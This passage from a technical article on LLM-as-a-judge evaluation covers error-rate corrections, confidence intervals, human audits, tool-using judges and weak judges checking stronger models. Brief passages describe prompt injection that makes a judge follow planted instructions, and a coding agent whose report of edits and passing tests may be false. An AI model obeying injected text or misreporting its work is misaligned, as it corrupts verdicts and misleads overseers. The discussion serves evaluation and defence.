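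The correction divides by *c* − *f*, which here multiplies any error in *r* by about 4.8. If the judge happens to reject 71 of 1,000 outputs instead of 61, the estimate rises from 10% to 14.8%. Even if *c* and *f* are known exactly, the usual 95% interval for 1,000 outputs (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of samples) runs from about 3% to 17%. The 1,000 verdicts estimate *b* about as precisely as 69 human labels would. When *c* equals *f*, the judge rejects good and bad outputs equally often, and its rejection rate contains no information about *b*.

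In practice, people also have to estimate *c* and *f*. Suppose they test the judge on 100 outputs known to be good. It will reject four on average, but it could easily reject two or six. If they estimate *f* at 2%, the corrected share is 17.8%, and if they estimate it at 6%, the share is 0.5%.

The correction also applies only to the group as a whole. A hospital can use it to estimate that about 75 of the 939 approved answers are bad, but not to identify which ones, so it doesn't protect a patient who receives one.

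### Confidence intervals for a judged score

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose that researchers routinely use this correction and report an interval with it. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers, 1 − *b*, but the algebra is the same.

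Their method needs a test set of *n* outputs that only the judge has labelled, and a calibration set that both the judge and people have labelled. If the calibration set has *m*₁ good outputs and *m*₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *b*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₁ ] / (*c* − *f*)²

The three terms in the square brackets reflect uncertainty about the rejection rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. More verdicts reduce only the term for the rejection rate. For the judge in the example, with 1,000 test outputs and a calibration set of 100 bad and 100 good outputs, the 95% interval is about 18 points either side of the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate *f*, because most outputs are good and a small error in *f* affects all the good ones. If people labelled a random sample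 of 200 outputs and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 4 points either side.

Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by choosing how many good and bad outputs go into the calibration set. They start with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each kind, and use it to decide where further labels would help most. The weak judge in the example would need about four good outputs for every bad one, but this narrows the interval only from 18 points to 16, because a better mix cannot make up for a small *c* − *f*.

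The researchers tested the method with a simulated judge that caught 70% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. Across 10,000 repetitions, the method's intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction moved the average bias towards zero for all six, but the intervals were between 18 and 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

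If people have to label outputs anyway, a judge is worth using only if the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when it does, on the generous assumption that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. A judge that is equally reliable on good and bad outputs must be right more than 85% of the time when half the outputs are bad, and about 93% of the time when a tenth are. Whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, while on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already did.

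This method still works when the calibration set and the test set have different shares of bad outputs, so people can collect calibration examples once and reuse them, provided that *c* and *f* stay the same. That is a strong assumption. Suppose models A and B both produce 10% bad outputs, but B's writing style makes the judge less likely to flag B's good outputs, so that *f* is 4% for A and 2% for B. If an evaluator measures *f* on A and uses it for both, the corrected estimates are 10% for A and 1.4% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify any calibration they share across models. Its checklist also includes reporting both of the judge's rates with confidence intervals, and the size of the calibration set.

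There are other ways to use the two rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into the estimation procedure, with an extension for judges that perform better on some kinds of output than on others. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, models each judge's bias from five human-labelled datasets and reports a largest error of 1.2%.

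### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels and does not need *c* and *f* separately. People label a random sample of the outputs that the judge has already assessed. The estimate is the share of bad outputs that people found in the sample, adjusted for how unusual the sample was in the judge's view:

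estimate = (human share in the sample) + (judge's rejection rate on all outputs − its rejection rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 outputs and find 24 bad ones, or 12%. The judge rejected 15 of those 200, or 7.5%, compared with 6.1% of the whole set. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the whole set, so the estimate for the whole set is 12% + 6.1% − 7.5% = 10.6%.

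Even a badly biased judge can leave this estimate unbiased, because its errors affect both rejection rates equally on average, but only if the sample is random. If people label outputs from last month and the judge assesses this month's, a change in the share of bad outputs will bias the result. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this failure in simulations and offer it as the main reason to prefer their method.

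A weak judge can still add noise. For the judge in the example, the formula above would give a variance about a fifth larger than that of the human labels alone. Multiplying the adjustment in brackets by a weight, here about one third, fixes this. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, n human labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The weak judge has ρ² = 0.07, so 200 human labels give the precision of about 215. With the stronger judge in the earlier table, which has ρ² = 0.39, they give the precision of about 328.

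Very small human samples also cause problems. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method and used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which people can inspect the results at any point and stop when they know enough. The method randomly selects outputs for human review and adjusts the selection probabilities as labels come in. The researchers tested it with simulated judges that were biased, that shared most of their errors, or that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The intervals remained valid in each test because their validity came from the random human audits. The judges' quality affected only how many human labels the method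 needed.

### The limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

The factor of two for correct-or-incorrect marking comes from counting the judge's errors. Accuracy here is the share of outputs that the judge marks correctly, and we assume that the judge rejects bad outputs more often than good ones. The model in the example makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, so a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 marking errors. If it catches 60 of the bad outputs, it misses 40, so it must reject at least 60 good ones to reach 100 errors. However many bad outputs it catches, it must reject at least as many good ones, so at least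 half of its rejections are false alarms.

The best judge that fits this description catches all 100 bad outputs but also rejects 100 good ones. Its verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with the human labels, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. This figure approaches 2 as bad outputs become rarer, but never reaches it. A more sophisticated formula would not help, because the correlation determines how much a pass/fail verdict can improve an estimate of the average.

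The savings that Dorner and colleagues found in practice were even smaller than the theoretical limit. But the limit does not apply when a judge marks answers more accurately than the assistant writes them, as a judge with the leaflet in its packet may do for dosage answers. The theorem is most discouraging for new models that may be better than any available judge. It applies to estimating a model's accuracy and does not limit how many faulty outputs a judge can stop.

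### Auditing with human labels

All of these methods need outputs that people have labelled. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends using a diverse set of good and bad outputs to refine the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match the human labels. The guide then calls for a test on new inputs, which is essential because a prompt adjusted to fit 50 examples will look better on those examples than on others.

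The choice of which outputs to label can badly distort the catch rate. Reviewing only the rejected outputs shows how many rejections were right, but not how many faults the judge missed. Suppose reviewers label all 61 rejected outputs in the example and a random 100 of the 939 that passed. They find 25 bad outputs among the rejected and about eight among the passed. Those eight represent about 75 bad outputs in the full set, so the true catch rate is 25 out of 100. Counting only the labeled outputs would give 25 out of 33, or 76%.

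Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests at least 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early-stage system, with deliberate coverage of edge cases and larger samples where the risk is higher. Deliberate coverage matters because, at a base rate of 10%, a random 100 outputs would contain only about ten bad ones, and a judge that caught three of them could have a true catch rate from 11% to 60%. Adding more bad outputs to the set gives a better estimate of *c*, but agreement and kappa on the enriched set will differ from their values in ordinary use. Commey notes that providers often update their models, sometimes without announcing a new version, so a developer who relies on a hosted judge should repeat the audit from time to time.

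Human labels contain errors too. Suppose reviewers recognise all 100 bad outputs in the example but also label 2% of the 900 good ones as bad. They then have 118 "bad" outputs, and a perfect judge would appear to catch only 85% of them. Researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few, and that reliable results generally take more than ten, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. On a fixed budget, many examples with a few raters each work better for comparing a system with the majority vote, while fewer examples with more raters each work better for measuring the range of opinion.

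### Damaging good answers on purpose

Auditors can reduce human labelling by taking answers known to be good and adding errors to them. For example, changing "eight tablets" to "ten tablets" in a correct answer about paracetamol produces a bad answer that nobody has to label. If the judge assesses each version separately, its verdicts on the damaged answers give an estimate of *c*, and its verdicts on the originals give an estimate of *f*.

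*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applied the idea to pairwise judging in four languages. The program damages a reference answer by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, removing names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences. The judge then sees the original and the damaged version in both orders and should prefer the original each time. KC tested a version of Qwen 2.5 7B compressed to run on a laptop, with ten reference answers per language.

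| Language | Prefers the original | Same verdict in both orders | Prefers the padded version | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The first column of results, which excludes ties, looks respectable except in Swahili. But even in Hindi, the judge changed its verdict on a third of the pairs when their order changed, and in Swahili it did so on more than half. The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency, then applies penalties for favouring a position or longer answers. KC proposes 0.65 as the minimum for deployment, and only Swahili scores below that.

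The weights and the threshold are KC's own choices, and they affect the result. The length penalty applies only when the judge prefers the padded version more than half the time, so Hindi is not penalized for its 25% and scores highest. The padding percentages are based on 40 judgments per language, so English and Hindi differ by only seven judgments (three against ten). The program removes names partly by looking for capital letters, which the usual scripts for Hindi and Arabic don't have, so the damage may differ across languages.

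More generally, a judge may catch planted faults much more often than the faults that models actually produce. KC acknowledges that the program does not cover subtle factual errors or fluent fabrications, the faults a minimal check most needs to catch. A good result on planted faults is therefore weaker evidence for a judge than a poor result is against it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues' *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, is a more configurable tool that generates stress tests for a particular combination of judge model and rubric.

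### Google's three-part audit

Google published guidance in October 2026 that combines several of these checks, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The guidance starts with stability, which developers test by running the judge several times on the same output and calculating how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) points out that researchers have studied stability less than accuracy or bias. Stability alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that passes everything is also perfectly stable.

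The guidance then calls for comparing the judge's verdicts with expert human decisions, using measures that correct for chance, such as kappa. Lagonsin reports the same concern as the arithmetic above, that a lenient judge can appear accurate on a test set of mostly valid items while failing to identify errors. A developer who follows this advice should still calculate the catch rate, since kappa doesn't measure how many faults the judge missed.

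A check can use several judges, each scoring one criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the score for accuracy. Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and comparing the results. If the models disagree, that is a good reason to ask a person. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two models that both learned the same wrong maximum dose of paracetamol would approve the same wrong answer.

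## What a judge gains and loses without tools

A developer could give the judge of the paracetamol answer a search engine to look up the leaflet. The argument for withholding the search engine rests on four claims: a judge without tools can do little harm itself, all its evidence is on record, it is cheap enough to run on every output, and it still catches enough bad outputs to be useful. The first three claims mostly hold. The fourth depends on whether the judge's packet contains the evidence needed to reach a verdict.

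### Harm, records and cost

A judge without tools can only return text, so it cannot delete a file, send a message or run a program that the checked model wrote. You et al. warn that access to search engines, code executors and databases exposes a judge to prompt injection, tool misuse and unintended side effects. Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to get a model to treat it as an instruction. If a judge that can write to a database opens a web page containing such text, it might alter records while checking an answer.

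A judge without tools can still follow an injected instruction in the answer it reads. The direct result is only a wrong verdict, but that can do a lot of harm if people let the verdict trigger an action. If a hospital's system sends every approved answer straight to the patient, one wrong approval sends the ten-tablet limit to someone who may follow it.

The claim about records is also roughly right. A developer can store the packet with the verdict, and a person or a newer judge can later examine exactly the text the judge saw. If the judge can search, the developer also has to save every page it opened, because web pages change. The longer record is harder to assess. You et al. point out that a verdict can look well supported even though the search returned weak evidence or the judge misread a tool's output.

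The record omits whatever the judge recalled from training, so it does not contain all the judge's evidence. It is most useful when the judge can answer the question from the packet alone.

A judge without tools needs only a single call, which is usually quicker and simpler than using tools. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a study of judges for clinical summaries, reports that its best judge took 22 seconds per evaluation. Search can take far more work. The fact-checker in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into single claims and by default allows up to three searches for each, so comparing two answers with 20 claims each could take 120 searches. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of model judges in software engineering,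 notes that running code requires people to put substantial effort into designing tests and setting up environments.

Not every tool is slow, though. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that their judge, which runs short Python programs, took no longer than text-only judges that reason at length. They had trained it on examples with short reasoning and few tool calls.

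The cost of each check determines how many outputs a developer can check. The weak judge from the previous section catches 25 of the 100 bad outputs among 1,000. If a judge with tools catches 90% of bad outputs but costs 20 times as much per check, the budget for 1,000 checks by the weak judge pays for only 50 with tools. A random 50 outputs contain about five bad ones, and the better judge catches four or five of them. On this budget, the judge with tools catches more bad outputs than the weak one only if it costs less than 3.6 times as much per check.

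You et al. suggest using a light assessment where that is sufficient and tools or human review where the evidence is weak. Like the "unknown" option, this works only if the light judge can detect when its evidence is weak.

### Evidence that the text leaves out

The output and context given to a judge without tools may lack evidence about the state of the world, such as whether a program ran or a file changed. They may also lack a fact that the judge does not know. You et al. treat both as the same limit, because in each case the verdict depends on information the judge was not given.

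Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to raise a program's time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The agent reports that it edited the settings file and that all 42 tests pass. A judge cannot tell from this report alone whether either claim is true. A log of the agent's commands helps, but even an accurate log may not show whether the new limit took effect. The agent may have edited the file while the program reads its settings from somewhere else. If none of the tests covers the time limit, they still pass, and the log looks the same as if the change had worked. A judge with tools can start the program and measure how long it waits.

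Someone could run that test first and put the result in the judge's packet, but they would have to know in advance which test matters. The result must also come from the program itself, because the agent's own account is the claim the judge is checking.

Gaps in a judge's knowledge can be just as hard to spot. One pair of answers from Findeis and colleagues' test data explains the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers are fluent, similar in style and full of dates and measurements. One gives the tower nine storeys and the other gives it eight, and each includes details that the other omits. The researchers had planted one to three errors in one of them. The disagreement over storeys shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a judge that doesn't know the number can't find out which. If it saw only one answer, it wouldn't have the disagreement as a warning.

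A judge can also reject good answers because of gaps in its knowledge. You et al. note that it may penalise a new but valid approach simply because the approach is unfamiliar. A developer might then get a false alarm when the checked model has more recent information than the judge.

In the study of clinical summaries, by contrast, the judge applied an established scoring guide, and its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human raters (1 is perfect agreement). Summaries suit a tool-free judge because the packet can include the notes being summarized. According to *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a trade report on a closely related journal article, having several agents judge together added complexity without beating the best single judge.

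Advice to patients is harder to judge from a packet. Its quality can depend on which drugs a clinic stocks and how far away the nearest hospital is, and a judge may know neither. A web search might not supply these facts, because much local knowledge isn't online. Including a description of the clinic in the packet might help more.

### Adding tools to an existing judge

Findeis and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and Apple, tested how much tools help judges that choose between two answers. Their system works in three steps:

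1. A language model answers set questions about each response, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. Its replies determine which tools the system uses.
2. The system runs those tools. A fact-checker splits the response into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for support. A code tool runs programs and can write extra tests for them. A mathematics tool uses code to check calculations.
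3. A language model reads the question, both responses and the tools' findings, then picks the better response.

If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of the original tool-free judge.

Judges were already close to perfect on parts of the existing benchmarks, so the researchers built harder tests. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 prompts twice and planted errors in one answer of each pair, as in the Pisa example. For code, they took 310 competition problems and paired a known correct solution to each with a failed attempt by GPT-4. For mathematics, they took the 116 school-level word problems from the GSM8k dataset that GPT-4o got wrong, and paired its answers with the correct ones. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems.

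The next table shows how often several judges picked the correct answer, where guessing would give about 50%. The simple prompt only asks which text is better. The ArenaHard prompt, which comes from an earlier benchmark, has more detailed instructions and tells the judge to write its own answer for comparison.

| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
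| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

On the factual answers, search raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with the simple prompt by 18 points, to 81%. The better prompt alone added 15 points, and adding search to it gained only two more, bringing it to 80%. That two-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The two scores with search are close because both versions share the same tool runs and differ only in the fallback judge, which was used for about 2% of the pairs. For comparison, three human annotators picked the correct answer 77% of the time on average when they didn't declare a tie.

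The three steps around the tools may also account for part of the gain. When GPT-4o had a search tool and a code interpreter without these steps, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, its output also often did not follow the required format. Even in the full system, a language model interprets the search results, and nothing else checks whether the web pages are reliable.

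The case for tools is clearest in judging code. Without them, every judge did worse than guessing, more often preferring GPT-4's failed programs to the correct ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest that this may come from a preference for text like the judge's own. Running the programs largely overcame the problem, and even GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 71% accuracy.

Adding tools had the opposite effect on HumanEval, a set of easier programming problems. GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97% there, and tools cut accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers suspect that running the code introduced noise. When a judge is nearly always right, a tool can correct only a few errors but may overturn many correct verdicts.

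The mathematics results conflict. On RewardMATH, tools helped under both prompts. On the hard GSM8k problems, the versions with tools reached around 56%, and GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat all of them. The researchers had chosen these problems because GPT-4o failed them, so they were an unusually severe test for that model.

Outside these subjects, on general chat and safety questions, the system used the original judge without tools 74% of the time, and its accuracy dropped by less than two points in the worst case. The researchers inspected 30 errors the system made when it did use tools. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, although the correct choice was the refusal. In 18 of the 30, including six of those nine, the judge was also wrong without tools.

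### TIR-Judge

Training may help models that use tools badly when a prompt merely offers them. Xu and colleagues, at Emory University and Google, trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, to run Python code while judging. Their TIR-Judge (short for "tool-integrated reasoning") writes reasoning and a short program, reads the program's output and continues, with at most three programs per verdict.

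The training used reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the judge also followed the output format, ran no more than three programs and wrote code that ran without errors. A correct verdict that broke any of these conditions earned a tenth of the reward. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, the judge had to decide without tools to earn the full reward, so it also learned when not to use them.

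The table compares an 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge with other judges on pairs of answers. PPE is a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. Its IFEval part tests whether an answer follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. IFBench also covers instruction following, and CodeJudgeBench covers code.

| Judge | PPE, average | IFEval part | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | JudgeBench |
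|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 65.5% | 58.4% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, code execution without training | 65.7% | 60.8% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 65.9% |
| RM-R1-Distill-7B, trained, no tools | 66.9% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, trained with code execution | 75.7% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| RRM-32B, trained, no tools | 75.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.3% | 76.0% |

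Without training, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on PPE with code execution but worse on the other three benchmarks. After training, the judge with tools clearly beat text-only judges of its size. RRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters and no tools, matched it on PPE and did better on CodeJudgeBench and JudgeBench. A bigger text-only judge can make up for the lack of a code executor on many tasks, but not on the IFEval part, where RRM-32B was more than 20 points behind.

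In one IFEval example, a user asked for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 Os in the first letter and 60 in the second but found lower-case words in the second, so it correctly chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B, without tools, counted 23 and 20 and concluded that both letters had too few. It then chose the second for having more Os, although by its own count that letter had fewer.

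In this example the packet contained every letter the judge needed, but the judge could not count reliably. A developer who knows that an instruction involves counting can have an ordinary program do it and add the total to the packet, which keeps the judge tool-free.

The judges in the table also differ in their training data, so for a more controlled comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same examples as their tool-using judge but with code execution switched off. The version with tools did consistently better on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only version did slightly better on chat and safety questions. Tools help with answers that a program can check, but not with judging whether a reply is tactful or safe.

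Stronger models can also use tools badly. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, a broad benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. The model sometimes called the tool too often and failed to finish. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less training to use tools well.

### Five agentic judges on three benchmarks

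You et al. compared TIR-Judge and four other agentic judges with three text-only judges trained to reason before deciding. They used published scores where available and ran the missing tests. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers. RM-Bench has 1,237 and tests whether a judge notices subtle errors when the style varies. JudgeBench has 620 pairs with objectively correct labels in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

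| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM-7B | Text-only | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1-Distill-7B | Text-only | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
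| Think-RM-7B | Text-only | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not uniformly better than text-only judges. On RM-Bench, only TIR-Judge beats the text-only judges, and on JudgeBench, two text-only judges score slightly higher than TIR-Judge.

The JudgeBench result for TIR-Judge appears to be a copying error. The overall score and four subject scores are identical to those that Xu and colleagues report for a 4-billion-parameter version that scores answers one at a time. The other two results in the row come from the 8-billion-parameter version that compares pairs of answers. That version scored 72.0% on JudgeBench, which would put TIR-Judge first on all three benchmarks. The broader conclusion still holds, because the other four agentic judges trail all three text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

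Some of the weak results probably reflect poor use of a capable model. Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent both ran on Qwen3-8B here. Xu and colleagues' plain judge, which used the same model to compare pairs without tools, scored 87.0%, 77.9% and 67.5% on the three benchmarks, well above both systems. The test conditions may differ, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but extra checking steps do not guarantee better verdicts. Themis did little better than chance on any benchmark. Findeis and colleagues could not get it above chance on their data, and they observed that its code tool requires ready-made tests, which ordinary pairs of answers don't include.

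The comparison also tests tools only partly. Some agentic judges work mainly by dividing the assessment among several model calls, and all three benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers. The benchmarks rarely require a judge to open a changed file, run a program in its real setting or find this year's leaflet, the tasks that put a text-only judge at the greatest disadvantage. You et al. call for tests in which the judge can inspect the state an agent leaves behind. They recommend reporting results separately by the evidence each judge could reach and, if judges may decline to answer, reporting how often they reach a verdict.

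## Judges weaker than the models they check

Tools and source documents give a judge evidence it lacks. They help less when the checked model is more capable than the judge, which is often the case when a developer uses a small judge to save money or an older model to check a newer one. The usual argument for relying on such a judge anyway is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

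### When checking is easier than producing

Sudoku illustrates the argument. Solving a hard puzzle can take a lot of trial and error, but a judge who could never solve it can still check a completed grid. The judge only has to confirm that the grid keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

The argument carries over to other tasks only if four things are true:

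- A check exists that takes much less skill than producing the answer.
- An answer that passes the check is almost certainly good.
- The judge can carry out the check accurately with what is in its packet.
- The checked model's errors do not fall mainly where the judge is blind.

Whether the errors fall in the judge's blind spots depends on the two models. The task largely determines the rest.

| Task | Much easier check? | Does passing settle it? | Can a tool-free judge do it? |
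|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though a small model may misread the grid |
| Proof | Usually | Yes, if every step holds | Only if it can follow every step |
| Factual essay | Only with the sources | No, since the essay may omit something important | Only with the sources in its packet |
| Design choice | Rarely | No | Only in part |

A judge can reject a proof after finding one broken step, without knowing a correct proof. But proofs in ordinary language skip steps, and filling in a skipped step can take as much skill as writing the proof. Checking a factual essay can even be harder than writing it, because a judge without the sources has to know the real date to catch one the model invented.

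The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one applies least well to design choices. Suppose an assistant recommends that a hospital keep appointments and prescriptions in one database instead of two. A judge can notice that the recommendation ignores a stated requirement, but to decide whether it is good, the judge has to work out how the alternatives would perform, which is most of the original task.

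Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what the argument requires when the checker has limited time and makes mistakes. They borrow from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Their reviewer accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it at the first failure. One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet *J* requirements. If it contains a conflict, a requirement picked at random exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, so a bad schedule survives *k* random checks with probability at most

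(1 − 1/*J*)^*k*

Each check is easy, but spot checks can miss a single error among many correct entries. With 100 requirements and one conflict, ten random checks miss the conflict about 90% of the time. Getting the miss rate below 5% takes 299 random checks if the same requirement can be picked more than once, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 in order.

Some tasks have far better checks. Suppose a model claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each a table of 100 by 100 numbers. Computing the product directly takes a million multiplications of individual numbers. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues also use as an example, picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five such checks take about 150,000 multiplications and have at most a 1 in 32 chance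 of missing a wrong product.

More checks also give the judge more chances to reject a correct answer by mistake. If a judge carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and every mistake leads it to reject the answer, a correct answer passes 20 checks only 67% of the time.

The guarantees in this theory depend on a known bound on how often a check accepts a false claim, whatever the prover says. A language-model judge rarely has such a bound, because its measured accuracy is an average over a test set. When Zhang and colleagues simulated the process with one language model questioning another, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

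Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how well the same models solve problems and check proposed answers, using programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because a judge that approved every answer would already be right 60–74% of the time.

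Proof grading gives a more encouraging result, though only when judges have a correct solution to refer to. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade 200 attempts at Olympiad problems with such a reference solution for each problem. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail grade on 87.5% of the attempts (85.1% averaged over four runs), and Claude Opus 4.7, at about 100 times the price, agreed on 85.5%. A judge that marked every attempt as a fail would have scored 71.5%. Grayzel cites a similar study without reference solutions in which cheap judges trailed the strongest ones by about 10%, so the reference seems to have spared the cheap judges the part of the work they could not do.

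### JudgeBench and the limits of cheap judges

*JudgeBench*, one of the benchmarks in the previous section, tests judges on this kind of hard case. When it appeared in 2024, strong judges such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. By 2025, the text-only RRM-32B had reached 76% accuracy.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran 17 judges on the 350 JudgeBench pairs whose answers GPT-4o had written. GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score. JEV, a commercial service that returns only a label and its probabilities, scored 12 points lower. Human reviewers examined 69 JudgeBench items on which at least one of these two judges disputed the official label. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one.

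The gap was much smaller on other tasks. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and factual claims with the evidence supplied. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. Li and colleagues describe this as the difference between verdicts a judge can read off the text and those it has to derive. A judge can read off its verdict on a factual essay when the sources are supplied, but without them its task is much closer to deriving one.

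A weak judge is more useful if it is less confident in the cases it is likely to get wrong. On the 3,744 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was 94.7% accurate, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6. Li and colleagues therefore built a cascade that accepts JEV's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, mostly from the easier benchmark RewardBench, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two harder sets, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

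The cascade works because a stronger judge handles the hard cases. A developer checking the strongest model available has no such judge. The JudgeBench result is also little evidence about that situation, because GPT-6 was grading answers from GPT-4o, a much older model.

### How trained judges age

Developers can make a small judge more accurate by training it on graded answers, but those answers come from the models that exist at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges grade answers from stronger models. They sorted nine open models into two groups by how often each model solved Olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weak models, which were mostly older, solved 17–26% of the problems, and the strong models solved 42–50%.

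The researchers paired one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem from each model's answers. They then trained each of three judge models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods. Some judges learned from the weak group's answers and others from the strong group's. The table summarises the results on new problems, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of model and method.

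| Comparison | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Judges trained on weak answers: accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
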